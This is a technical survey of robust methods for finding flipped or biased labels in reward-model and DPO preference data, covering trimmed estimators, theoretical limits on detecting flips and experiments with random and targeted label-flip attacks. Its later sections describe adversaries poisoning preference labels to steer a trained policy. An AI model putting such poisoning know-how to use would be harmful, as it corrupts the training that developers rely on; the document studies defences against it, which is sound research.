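Suppose the errors in clean ratings are normal with mean zero, and 20% of all ratings are bad, with the same scatter but too high by an average of δ standard deviations of the clean noise. With the noise of 8 points used earlier, the bad ratings are on average 12 points too high when δ = 1.5 and 48 points too high when δ = 6. Suppose also that the filter is given the true line, the noise level, the 20% share and δ, so it has nothing left to estimate.

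The best the filter can do is flag a rating when it is more likely to be bad than clean. Let r be the residual and φ the standard normal density. Clean ratings occur at r with density 0.8·φ(r) and bad ones with density 0.2·φ(r − δ). The second is larger when

φ(r − δ) / φ(r) = e^(δr − δ²/2) > 4.

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the best cut:

r > δ/2 + ln(4)/δ.

No other rule based on the residual makes fewer mistakes on average. The table shows how it performs.

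| Shift δ | Best cut | Bad ratings caught | Clean ratings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.23 | 99.7% | 0.06% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1.96 | 85% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 43% | 4.7% | 70% |
| 1 | 1.89 | 19% | 3.0% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 54% |

At δ = 6 the filter is nearly perfect. At δ = 1.5 it makes about 150 mistakes per 1,000 ratings, compared with 200 if it flagged nothing. At δ = 0.5 the cut is back above 3, because the shift is small and most ratings are clean, so only a very high rating is more likely to be bad than clean.

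A lower cut catches more of the bad ratings but also flags more of the clean ones. To catch 90% of the bad ratings at δ = 1.5, the cut has to fall to 0.22, which flags 41% of the clean ratings and lowers precision to 35%. A real filter has to estimate the line from the contaminated data, so it will generally do worse than these figures.

### What LTS does with the shifted ratings

We can calculate the systematic error of LTS on these ratings when the model is a single constant. The table gives this error for very large samples when LTS keeps 80% of the ratings, which is exactly the clean share.

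| Shift δ | Error of the ordinary mean | Error of LTS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1.20 | less than 0.01 |

LTS works very well against distant errors but helps little against close ones. Its error is largest at a shift of about 1.5, where the bad ratings are far enough away to distort the fit but close enough that LTS keeps them. Riani and colleagues describe an earlier simulation with the same pattern, in which a cluster of outliers moved around a regression line. LTS had negligible bias when the cluster was very close to the line or far from it, and the bias was appreciable only at distances in between.

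The errors in the table are modest. On the 100-point scale, 0.19 is about 1.5 points, and a uniform error of that size would not change which response scores higher. An error that affects only some responses matters more. For example, if the inflated ratings all belong to long answers, the model will learn to favour length.

LTS is worse at filtering than at estimation. At δ = 1.5, it discards 200 of every 1,000 ratings, of which about 86 are bad and 114 are clean, because it trims both ends of the distribution and hardly any bad ratings are at the lower end. Keeping only half the ratings reduces the error from 0.19 to 0.15, but LTS then discards about 354 clean ratings along with 146 bad ones. As trimming gets heavier, the estimate approaches the peak of the combined distribution, which the bad ratings have moved to 0.14.

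More data doesn't help either. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues simulated nearly the same case, a Huber mixture with a shift of 2. The uncorrected LTS test wrongly rejected a true hypothesis 39% of the time with 25 observations and 99.8% of the time with 1,600, because the standard error shrank while the systematic error stayed the same.

Errors close to the fitted trend can also be easy to find in one part of a dataset and impossible to find in another. Riani and colleagues show 180 trade records from two firms, each with its own relationship between the two recorded quantities. The firms' lines are clearly distinct at high values but overlap at low values, where Riani and colleagues think the records are probably impossible to separate. The same could happen with ratings if two groups of annotators agreed about short answers but disagreed about long ones. A filter would then mostly remove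 the smaller group's ratings of long answers.

They also found that several highly robust methods, including LTS, had similar properties when the outliers were far from the rest of the data but differed markedly as the outliers moved closer. A test with gross errors is therefore a poor guide to which filter will work best on subtle ones.

### Why the theory needs a gap

LTS is the maximum likelihood estimator under a model in which every bad label's error lies outside the range of the good labels' errors. The shifted ratings come close to meeting this condition only when the shift δ is large. The largest error among the 800 clean ratings is typically about 3.2. Nearly all of the 200 bad ratings have errors above that when δ = 6, but only about nine do when δ = 1.5.

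The range also widens as the dataset grows, because larger samples from a normal distribution contain more extreme values. Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen note that a value can be an outlier in one sample but not in a larger one. A rating with a fixed error of 3.5 would usually lie outside the range of 800 clean ratings but well inside the range of a million.

Their regression results allow some overlap between good and bad errors. In their example, the largest good error is about √(2 ln h), where h is the number of good observations, and the bad errors may start 1 unit below that. Bad errors can therefore lie near the edge of the range of good errors, but not in the middle of it.

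Even bad errors just outside the range of the good errors can make tests on the slope unreliable in samples of realistic size. In simulations where such errors pulled the LTS line towards them, a 5% test rejected the true slope 88% of the time with 100 observations, 28% with 1,600 and 6.5% with 6,400.

The older large-sample theory allows good and bad errors to overlap, but its formulas depend on the unknown contamination. It treats all the errors as draws from one distribution F, which mixes clean and bad. If LTS keeps a share λ of the observations, the variance of the kept residuals, in units of the clean noise variance, approaches

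(1/λ) · ∫ x² dF(x), taken from −c to c,

where c is the cutoff that leaves a share λ inside. Calculating this requires F, and therefore the distribution of the bad errors. The variance of the LTS coefficients has the same problem. Analysts usually calculate both as if all the errors were normal, which assumes away the contamination that led them to use LTS. The standard regression version also requires F to be symmetric, so it doesn't cover a shift in one direction.

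### How much one label can reveal

A preference label gives even less evidence of an error than a rating does, because it can only agree with the scores or contradict them, while a rating can differ from them by a small or large amount. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) works out how much a single label can reveal about whether it was flipped when the true margin d is known.

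Suppose a comparison is equally likely to have a flipped label or a clean one. A clean label contradicts the scores with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), by the Bradley–Terry formula. A flipped label agrees with the scores with the same probability, because it reverses a clean label that would have contradicted them. If the filter flags every contradicted label, it is therefore wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

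in both cases.

No rule does better than flagging the labels that contradict the fitted trend. Since a label either agrees with the trend or contradicts it, there are only four fixed rules: flag contradicting labels, flag agreeing labels, flag everything or flag nothing. Flagging everything or nothing is wrong half the time, and flagging agreeing labels is wrong more than half the time unless the margin is zero. Choosing among the rules at random averages their error rates, so it cannot beat the best of them.

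| Size of the margin | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% |
| 1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 3.5 | 2.9% |

The calculation already uses the true margins, so a larger reward model can't improve on these figures by estimating the margins better. Improving on them requires information other than the label and the margin.

Finding every flip with no mistakes is much harder. For large margins the error rate is close to e^(−|d|), so a filter makes about n·e^(−|d|) mistakes on n comparisons. This falls below one only when |d| exceeds ln n. Luo and colleagues prove that if every margin is at least (1 + a)·ln n for some fixed a > 0, the probability that the best rule recovers all the flips approaches 1 as n grows. The chance of any mistake is then at most n^(−a).

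With n = 10,000 comparisons, ln n is 9.2. If every margin were that large, annotators would choose the better response 9,999 times out of 10,000, and the filter would still make one mistake on average. Reducing the chance of any mistake to 10% requires every margin to be about 11.5, and few pairs of plausible answers have a margin that large.

They also prove the converse. If a fixed share of the comparisons has margins below some limit, the chance of recovering all the flips falls to zero as n grows. Just 100 comparisons with a margin of 2 reduce it to about three in a million. No method can therefore reliably find every flip from single labels in ordinary preference data, though a filter can be useful without doing so.

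### When a contradicted label is probably clean

The calculation above assumed that half the labels were flips, which is far too many for real data. Suppose instead that 10% of labels are flips, scattered at random. Among the labels that contradict the scores, the odds of a flip against a clean label are

(0.1 / 0.9) · e^|d| = e^|d| / 9.

A contradicted label is more likely than not to be a flip only if the margin |d| is above ln 9, or about 2.2.

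| Size of the margin | Labels that contradict the scores | Share of those that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 12% | 79% |

Among 1,000 comparisons with a margin of 2, about 195 labels contradict the scores, of which 88 are flips and 107 are clean. Another 12 flips agree with the scores, so they look correct. Flagging every label that contradicts the scores therefore makes 119 mistakes (107 clean labels flagged and 12 flips missed), while flagging nothing makes 100. Below a margin of 2.2, leaving every label alone makes the fewest mistakes.

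In general, if a share ρ of labels are random flips, a label that contradicts the true scores is probably a flip when its predicted probability under those scores is below ρ. This requires a margin of 2.9 for 5% flips, 2.2 for 10% and 1.4 for 20%. The same reasoning gives the ln(4)/δ in the cut for ratings, where 4 is the ratio of clean to bad ratings at 20% contamination.

The rule depends on the fitted margins being the right size. As the last section showed, trimming inflates them, so a comparison with a true margin of 1 can get a fitted margin of 3. If its label contradicts the fit, the label then looks probably flipped when it is more likely to be clean.

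The calculation of the required margin also assumes that flips are equally common at every margin. If most errors come from careless clicks on easy comparisons, or an adversary targets clear cases, a contradiction at a large margin is stronger evidence of a flip. Knowing where errors are likely can also lower the required margin. If 40% of the labels on one topic are flips, a margin of 0.4 is enough to suspect a contradicted label there.

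### A third of labels can contradict the scores without any flips

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a simulation that gives an idea of how common clean contradictions can be. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a smaller language model and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons.

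They labelled these comparisons twice, first without noise, so that the response with the higher score always won, and then at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The two sets of labels disagreed on 33.6% of comparisons, the rate we would expect if the two scores differed by about 0.7 in every comparison.

These roughly 100,000 disagreements are labels that an error-free annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model would give, so none of them is a flip in the sense used here. An auditor who treated the higher-scoring response as correct would still count a third of the dataset as wrong. The 33.6% depends on the scale of that reward model's scores and on how similar the sampled responses were, so it isn't an estimate for human data.

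The researchers then trained smaller reward models on increasing amounts of each kind of data. They used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and scored the chosen response with the large model. With noiseless labels, the best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The random labels showed the same trend with a slightly looser fit. For the smallest model, the curve explained 95% of the variation instead of 99%.

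This shows that reward models can keep improving on data full of clean contradictions. The contradictions may still do harm, because a model can improve at a similar rate while performing worse throughout. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noisy case needs more data before the randomness averages out.

Random variation can average out when each response is compared many times. In the theoretical argument, every response in a set is compared with every other and scored by the share of its comparisons it wins. With 1,000 comparisons per response, the standard error of that share is at most about 1.6 percentage points. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair, so the averaging had to come from what the model learned across similar responses.

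A filter would need the large model's scores to remove exactly the contradicted labels. In practice, it has only the scores of a model fitted to the same data, so it will remove the labels that disagree with that model, including those that could have corrected its mistakes.

### Which hidden errors change the ranking

If the filter can't find close errors, the next question is how much harm they do. Random flips are fairly benign. If a share ρ of labels are random flips, the probability that the recorded label favours A is

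ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · σ(d),

where σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability. As long as ρ is below one half, this probability still rises with d and still exceeds 50% exactly when A has the higher score. With 10% flips, true margins of 1, 2 and 3.5 look like margins of 0.78, 1.42 and 1.96. However clear the comparison, the apparent margin can't exceed ln 9. The margins shrink but keep their order.

A linear reward model has to fit these shrunken margins with one set of coefficients. Luo and colleagues explain that if the features are rotationally symmetric, meaning equally spread in every direction, random flips shrink the coefficients but keep their proportions, which leaves the ranking intact. The proportions hold because any feature unrelated to the true preference is equally likely to favour either response at every margin, so its effects cancel and its coefficient stays at zero.

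Shrinking every coefficient by the same factor doesn't change which response scores higher, but it makes the model underconfident. When developers use the scores to train a language model, it also weakens the push towards high scores, though they can compensate by strengthening the optimisation.

Random flips reduce precision, but collecting more labels can make up for this. Near a margin of zero, flips at rate ρ multiply the information in a label by (1 − 2ρ)². A label therefore carries 64% as much information as a clean one at 10% flips, and only 16% as much at 30%.

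Luo and colleagues tested these effects in simulations with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and 10 or 50 features. They measured error as the angle between the fitted and true coefficients. When 10% to 40% of labels were flipped at random, an ordinary logistic fit was off by 22 degrees on average, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the correct labels. Trimmed likelihood was also off by 22 degrees. None of the robust methods they tried improved on the ordinary fit by more than about half a degree.

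Trimming did change the size of the coefficients. The first two columns of results in the table below give the relative error, which is the distance between the fitted and true coefficient vectors divided by the length of the true vector. The last two give the angle in a second set of simulations, where flips were more common at high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference.

| Flip rate | Relative error, random flips: ordinary fit | Relative error, random flips: trimmed fit | Angle, feature-dependent flips: ordinary fit | Angle, feature-dependent flips: trimmed fit |
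|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.72 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 58° | 59° |

Random flips shrink the coefficients and trimming inflates them, so part of trimming's benefit under random flips probably comes from the two distortions offsetting each other. With no flips, only the inflation remains, and trimming more than quadruples the relative error.

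Trimming helped only slightly with the feature-dependent flips. Even a fit to the correct labels was off by 9 degrees, and at a 20% flip rate trimming removed about a seventh of the error above that baseline. At 40%, no method recovered the direction. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers tuned every method on labels they knew to be clean.

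The features in this second set were skewed. When the features were symmetric, flips tied to the unrelated feature didn't bias the direction. The feature made errors more frequent but didn't make them favour one side, as might happen if annotators skimmed long answers and chose carelessly. Differences between two responses in random order are symmetric around zero, so the angles in the table may overstate the effect of this kind of error in real comparisons.

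Errors that consistently favour one side are more dangerous, and symmetric features offer no protection against them. Suppose the correct preference depends only on accuracy, but annotators judge by

0.87 × (difference in accuracy) + 0.5 × (difference in length).

This direction is 30 degrees away from the correct one. For simplicity, the example assumes that the two features are on the same scale and rotationally symmetric, and that labels contain no random noise. Annotators then choose the wrong response whenever its advantage in length is more than 1.7 times its deficit in accuracy. That happens in 30/180 of comparisons, or 17%.

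A reward model with coefficients of 0.87 and 0.5 fits all of these labels, including the wrong ones, so a filter has no contradictions to find, even though the share of wrong labels is within the 15% to 20% range estimated earlier. Luo and colleagues use the same construction to show that an ordinary fit can start in the wrong direction, and that their own method, which gives each comparison a reliability weight, would then keep that direction.

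Most of the wrong labels in this example are on comparisons where the two responses are fairly close in accuracy. These are hard to check even with the correct model. Luo and colleagues point out that clear comparisons determine the direction of the coefficients and close calls determine their size. A label is almost certain to agree with the scores whether the margin is 8 or 16, so clear comparisons can't show which margin is right. Only the rate at which labels contradict the scores among close calls can show that, and random flips there raise the rate in a way that no method can separate from ordinary disagreement.

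### Repeated labels, trusted data and further trimming

Asking several people about the same pair gives more information than a single label. Suppose the margin is 1 and each annotator independently flips 10% of labels. One label favours the better response 68% of the time, and the majority of five does so 82% of the time. At a margin of 2, the corresponding figures are 80% and 95%.

Repeated labels give a better estimate of how often people prefer A, which is what the reward model has to learn. They also help to distinguish a close call from a probable error. A 3–2 split suggests that the responses are similar, while four new labels that all oppose the recorded one suggest that the recorded one is an error. Even then, they don't show whether the first annotator slipped or sincerely disagreed with the others.

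If reliability varies between comparisons, repeated labels of the same comparison are essential. Luo and colleagues note that one label is a single draw from a distribution that depends on the comparison's reliability. One label can't show whether that reliability is 60% or 90%, just as one coin toss can't show how biased a coin is.

Repeated labels don't help against a bias that the annotators share. If all five annotators favour longer answers, the majority will favour them even more consistently than one annotator would. The remedy is a set of trusted labels from a source without that bias, such as experts who check accuracy directly.

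In the length example, about 17 of 100 randomly chosen comparisons with correct labels would contradict the biased model. If the pairs were chosen so that the shorter response was the more accurate one, about 33 of 100 would. A small trusted set can therefore reveal an error that no number of ordinary labels would reveal, especially if its pairs are chosen to test the suspected bias.

Experiments in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) support this. The researchers flipped preference labels to create a bias towards either long or sycophantic responses, then trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. To find the length-biased labels, they used a validation set of 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. They estimated how each training label affected the model's performance on this set with an influence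 function, and flagged labels whose scores passed a threshold.

This method outperformed all baselines on both kinds of bias. But the researchers created the biases themselves, so they knew which validation sets to build. A set of concise answers, for example, is unlikely to reveal a bias towards confident wrong ones.

Trimming more labels adds no such information and can remove some that the data already contain. Suppose annotators in the length example make the biased choice in only 80% of the cases where length outweighs accuracy. The correct model then fails to fit the flipped labels, which make up 13.3% of all labels. The biased model fails to fit only the correct labels in the other 20% of those cases, which make up 3.3% of all labels.

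If the user trims 5% of the labels, trimming under the biased model first removes the correct labels that contradict it, and the model fits all the rest. If the user trims 15%, the correct model and every direction between the two can also fit all the labels they keep, so the trimmed data no longer give any reason to prefer one of them.

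## Tests of trimming on preference data

In *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience*, Xu, Yan and Yao (2014) used LTS to find unreliable answers from internet users who compared the quality of multimedia items two at a time. They gave each item a score, coded each label as +1 or −1 and repeated the refitting step described earlier.

With this coding, LTS can discard strongly correct labels first, but only when their fitted margins exceed 2. If users compare every pair of items equally often, the margins in the first fit stay below 2, so LTS discards the contradicted labels first. The method gave results comparable to an older lasso-based approach and ran up to 190 times faster. One version doesn't need the number of bad labels in advance.

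Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, prove that a closely related procedure finds every bad label under certain conditions, even if the user sets the number to discard somewhat too high. The bad labels must be few and stand out clearly from the noise. With 10 items and one comparison per pair, the limit is one bad label among 45. With 100 items, it is 16 among 4,950, or 0.3%. The procedure may work well beyond these limits, but the proof doesn't cover the 15% to 20% that seems realistic for human preference data.

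The approach also relies on repeated comparisons of the same items, but in most preference datasets each response appears in only one comparison. A separate score for every response would then fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and leave no residuals to trim. A reward model avoids this by using the same coefficients for all responses.

There appears to be no published test of LTS itself on labels for a reward model or DPO, so the evidence comes from related methods. Mandal and colleagues provide theory for trimmed likelihood, and Luo and colleagues tested it in simulations. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses a less closely related method, training two reward models that filter out suspected bad labels for each other.

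### Trimmed likelihood on simulated labels

Luo and colleagues simulated random label flips for 12 combinations of sample size, number of features and spread of margins, with 100 datasets for each combination and flip rate. Averaged over flip rates of 10% to 40%, the relative error was 0.410 for trimmed likelihood, 0.632 for the ordinary logistic fit and 0.162 for a fit to the true labels. Trimming therefore removed almost half of the error that the flips added. But it left the angle error unchanged at 22 degrees, so a developer who used the reward model only to rank responses would have gained essentially nothing.

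Trimming worked much better on clear-cut flips. In this test, the researchers flipped 5% or 10% of all labels, but only on comparisons whose margin was at least a chosen threshold. The table shows how well trimming found the flipped labels.

| Smallest margin of a flipped comparison | Detection rate | Swamping rate | Precision | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 1.3% | 82% | 6.4° |
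| 2.5 | 86% | 0.8% | 89% | 6.2° |
| 3.5 | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 5.4° |
| 4.5 | 98% | 0.2% | 97% | 5.0° |

At a threshold of 3.5, the angle error was 8.6 degrees for the ordinary fit and 4.5 degrees for the fit to the true labels. Trimming removed about three quarters of the 4.1-degree difference, and this time it improved the ranking as well as the size of the coefficients.

Trimming also compared well with more elaborate methods. Luo and colleagues' weighting method detected 95% of the flips at this threshold and flagged 0.8% of the clean labels. Two others detected 99% of the flips but flagged 15% and 35% of the clean labels. A developer who planned to delete the flagged comparisons would probably prefer trimming to those two methods.

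However, the clear-cut design favours any filter. The margins have a standard deviation of 4, so only about 13% of clean labels contradict the true scores, compared with 19% to 33% in the random-flip simulations, where the standard deviation was between 1 and 2.5. The flips are also concentrated in the comparisons above the threshold. At a threshold of 3.5 and a flip rate of 10%, about a quarter of these comparisons have a flipped label, so a contradiction there is very suspicious.

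### What clean validation labels contributed

In these simulations, the researchers held out 20% of the comparisons, with their correct labels, to choose the trimming level. For trimmed likelihood, they tried a small grid of levels and kept the one whose fit gave the lowest average logistic loss on the held-out comparisons. With 8,000 comparisons, this requires 1,600 labels known to be correct.

The chosen trimming levels were very close to the true share of flipped labels. At a threshold of 3.5, the detection and swamping rates imply that the method discarded about 7.4% of the labels on average, when 7.5% were flipped. The common LTS setting of h = 0.75n discards 25% of the labels, so with 10% flipped, its precision could be no higher than 40% even if it caught every flip.

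Tuning the trimming level on ordinary validation labels would not solve the problem. The ordinary logistic fit minimises log-loss on the training labels, errors included. If the validation labels contain the same kinds of errors, no trimmed fit can do better on them, apart from sampling error, so tuning would tend to pick the lowest trimming level available. The bounded validation loss mentioned earlier would reduce this tendency, but Luo and colleagues didn't test one with trimming.

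When there were no flips, trimming probably did so much worse than the ordinary fit because the grid of trimming levels didn't include zero. Zero trimming would have reproduced the ordinary fit and scored better on the clean validation labels, so tuning would have selected it. A grid for tuning the trimming level should therefore include zero.

### How well a language model's margins identify flips

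Luo and colleagues also ran DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They used 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset, and flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They tested their weighting method but not trimming. The results are still relevant to trimming, because the method flags a comparison when the model's margin contradicts the label strongly enough, and a trimming filter would have to rely on the same margins.

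| Flip rate | Share flagged | Detection rate | Swamping rate | Precision | Flip rate after deleting the flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 24% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 30.7% | 11.4% | 40% | 16.3% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 29.6% | 12.9% | 50% | 25.7% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At the middle flip rate, deleting the flagged comparisons would have removed 15% of the data but reduced the share of flips only from 20% to about 16%. Trimming may perform somewhat better than this, since some of the original labels were presumably already wrong and the table counts them as clean.

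These flips were random, so many fell on close comparisons, where a single label carries little information. The detection rates therefore can't be compared directly with the 94% for clear-cut flips in the simulations. Clear-cut flips might be easier to find in a language model too, but the researchers didn't test this.

A second epoch seemed to improve precision, which ranged from 17% to 42% across the three flip rates after one epoch and from 24% to 50% after two. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to sharper margins, which fits the earlier finding that mislabelled comparisons separate from the rest only late in training. But the one-epoch runs used a looser cutoff for flagging, which may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which probably limits memorisation. A model trained in full for several epochs could start to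 fit the flipped labels.

The trained policies performed better than expected from the flags. A separate reward model compared their answers with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of these comparisons and the weighting method won 55.1%. However, the weighting method also won 52.8% when no labels were flipped. Another method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average, although it corrected flipped and clean labels to the same extent. A better policy is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the flipped labels.

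Accuracy on held-out labels gave the opposite ranking. After two epochs, ordinary DPO matched an average of 65.2% of the clean test labels across the three flip rates, and the weighting method matched 63.0%.

### Trimming by potential influence

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use a rule called Trim-K, which removes the K comparisons whose labels, if flipped, could change training the most, whether or not those labels look wrong.

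The rule is based on a property of DPO with linear scores. Let v be the preferred response's features minus those of the other response, and let m be the signed margin. The label pulls the coefficients in the direction of v with strength β·(1 − σ(m)) per unit of v. If someone flips the label, it pulls in the opposite direction with strength β·σ(m). The total change is β·v, because the two strengths add up to β whatever the margin is. The potential influence of a flip is therefore

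s = β · (length of v).

This score doesn't depend on the label or on the fitted model, so a program can compute it once before training. The user supplies K, an upper limit on the number of flips, and the program discards the K comparisons with the largest scores.

Unlike trimming by fit, Trim-K ignores the labels, so it doesn't preferentially remove comparisons that contradict the fitted model, and it doesn't inflate the coefficients as trimmed likelihood does. Its disadvantage is that it removes the comparisons with the largest feature differences, which are often the most informative.

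### The guarantee and its limits

Yang and colleagues bound the effect of the flips on the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the coefficients. Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K discarded scores, and δ the largest score that remains. For any set of at most K flips, the gradient after trimming differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

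(K·δ + S)/N + K·δ/(N − K).

The first term covers the loss of clean comparisons, and the second covers flipped labels that remain after trimming. If a few comparisons have much larger scores than the rest, δ is small and the remaining flips can have little effect.

For example, if 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 1, the rest have a score of 0.5, and K = 100, then the first term of the bound is 0.15 and the second is 0.056, for a total of 0.206. Without trimming, 100 flips could change the gradient by at most 100/1,000 = 0.10, so the bound with trimming is about twice as large.

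This is true in general, because S/N is already the most that K flips can do to untrimmed DPO, and the formula adds to it. The guarantee therefore limits the damage but doesn't show that trimming reduces it. Yang and colleagues give a sharper version that replaces the first term with the actual effect of discarding the clean comparisons. That effect may be much smaller, but calculating it requires knowing the clean labels.

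A further result turns the gradient bound Δ into a bound on the coefficients. If training stays within a limited region, the coefficients never differ from those of a clean run by more than Δ/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. When μ is small, this bound is very loose. A penalty on the squared distance from the starting coefficients helps by changing the bound to

(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ),

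where λ is the strength of the penalty and R is the radius of the region. The penalty makes the fit more stable but also prevents it from learning everything in the clean data.

### Results with 30% of labels flipped

The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. A small frozen text encoder supplied 384 features for each response. The researchers trained linear DPO policies on the original labels and on versions with 48,000 labels flipped, and set K to the same number.

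They measured how far each policy ended up from the one trained on the original labels. For each of 5,000 held-out prompts, they assembled 100 candidate responses, consisting of the two original responses and 98 sampled from the training data. If the clean policy gives response j probability p_j and the other policy gives it q_j, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ p_j · log(p_j / q_j),

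averaged over the prompts. Identical policies have a distance of 0. At a distance of 0.289, responses that the clean policy would choose are typically about 25% less probable under the other policy. This is a measure of change, not of quality, and the original labels contain errors of their own.

| Labels | DPO | Trim-K | Soft version | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
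| Clean, K = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Random flips | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Flips on the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| Targeted attack | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.130 | 0.118 |

The soft version keeps all the comparisons but gives the K with the highest scores less weight.

Trim-K did best when the flips were on the comparisons with the highest scores, where it reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case possible, since the attack flipped exactly the 48,000 comparisons that the rule discards. The remaining labels were all original, so the 0.018 comes entirely from the lost data. Trim-K gave the same distance on clean data when the researchers wrongly set K to 48,000, while the soft version had a distance of only 0.007 in that test.

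Random flips are probably more relevant to ordinary annotation mistakes. With these flips, the distance fell only from 0.041 to 0.039, a change smaller than the standard deviation between Trim-K runs (0.003). About 30% of the discarded comparisons were flips, the same share as in the whole dataset, so trimming didn't make the remaining data cleaner. A loss function that corrects for a known flip rate reduced the distance to 0.010, but the researchers had given it the true rate.

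In the targeted attack, which aims to push the policy towards a particular outcome, plain trimming was worse than not trimming. It discarded 42% of the flips, along with 27,768 clean comparisons. That reduced the share of flips from 30% to 25%, but this overstates the benefit, because about 35,000 of the 160,000 comparisons had a score of zero and so had no effect on training. The encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response together, so it probably never reached the response when the prompt was long. An attacker has no reason to flip the zero-score comparisons. If none of the flips were among them, trimming reduced the share of flips among comparisons that affect training only from 38% to 36%.

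Under the targeted attack, adding the penalty changed the distance far more than trimming did. The penalty reduced the distance for ordinary DPO from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118. But the penalty alone produced a distance of 0.069 on clean data, so it would have been harmful if the labels were mostly correct. With random flips, it more than doubled the distance.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which comparisons were removed by discarding the same number at random, with the penalty still in place. Random removal was worse than trimming by potential influence by 0.028 when the flips were on the highest scores and by 0.009 in the targeted attack. It was better by 0.004 with random flips and by 0.009 on clean data. If the errors come from careless annotators, trimming by potential influence may therefore be worse than using a smaller dataset.

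### A warning for trimming by fit

The same experiment included a method that is closer to LTS in spirit. Dr. DPO gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss, so it acts like a gradual form of trimming by fit. On clean data, it ended up almost exactly where ordinary DPO did. With flipped labels, its distances were much larger:

| Labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.039 |
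| Flips on the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.423 | 0.018 |
| Targeted attack | 0.289 | 1.066 | 0.335 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that once the model starts to fit the flipped labels, the clean comparisons that oppose them look corrupted and lose weight. Trimmed likelihood could fail in the same way, because it also judges labels by a fit that the flips have influenced. The results don't prove that it would, since Dr. DPO never removes a comparison completely and the researchers tried only one setting of its weighting constant. The possibility is still a reason to be cautious about extending the good results on clear-cut flips to a deliberate attack, especially one that affects 30% of the labels.

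The correction for a known flip rate was the best method for random flips, but it also failed in the targeted attack, with a distance of 1.079. The flip rate alone is therefore not enough to choose a method.

### Other datasets and a small neural network

The targeted attack gave similar results in smaller tests on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which used 6,000 training comparisons from each dataset and flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. Plain trimming was worse than ordinary DPO in 11 of the 12 cases and about equal in the other. With the penalty, trimming beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets at 20% and 30%, but its results were nearly the same as those of the penalty without trimming. At 5%, the penalty did more harm than the attack.

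Another test used a small neural network with eight hidden units. The potential influence of flipping a label then changes during training, so the guarantee no longer applies. In a targeted attack on 30% of the labels, the average distance was 0.213 for DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. With the penalty, these fell to 0.141 and 0.115. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps only reduced the distance for Trim-K without the penalty from 0.297 to 0.294. This network is far smaller than a real reward model, so the test is weak evidence of how the rule would work at full scale.

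### The cost of a wrong K

To test the effect of a wrong estimate of the share of bad labels, Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a targeted attack and varied K from 0% to 32% of the dataset. The table gives the distance from the clean policy for some of these values. These distances use only the two original responses to each prompt, so they aren't comparable with those from the 100-response test.

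| Assumed share of flips | SHP | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SHP, penalty | HH-RLHF, penalty | UltraFeedback, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.064 | 0.030 |
| 4% | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| 16% | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| 32% | 0.089 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.029 |

Without the penalty, every nonzero value of K gave a worse result than no trimming, and larger values generally did more harm. With the penalty, the choice of K, even a wrong one, hardly mattered, mainly because trimming contributed so little to the result.

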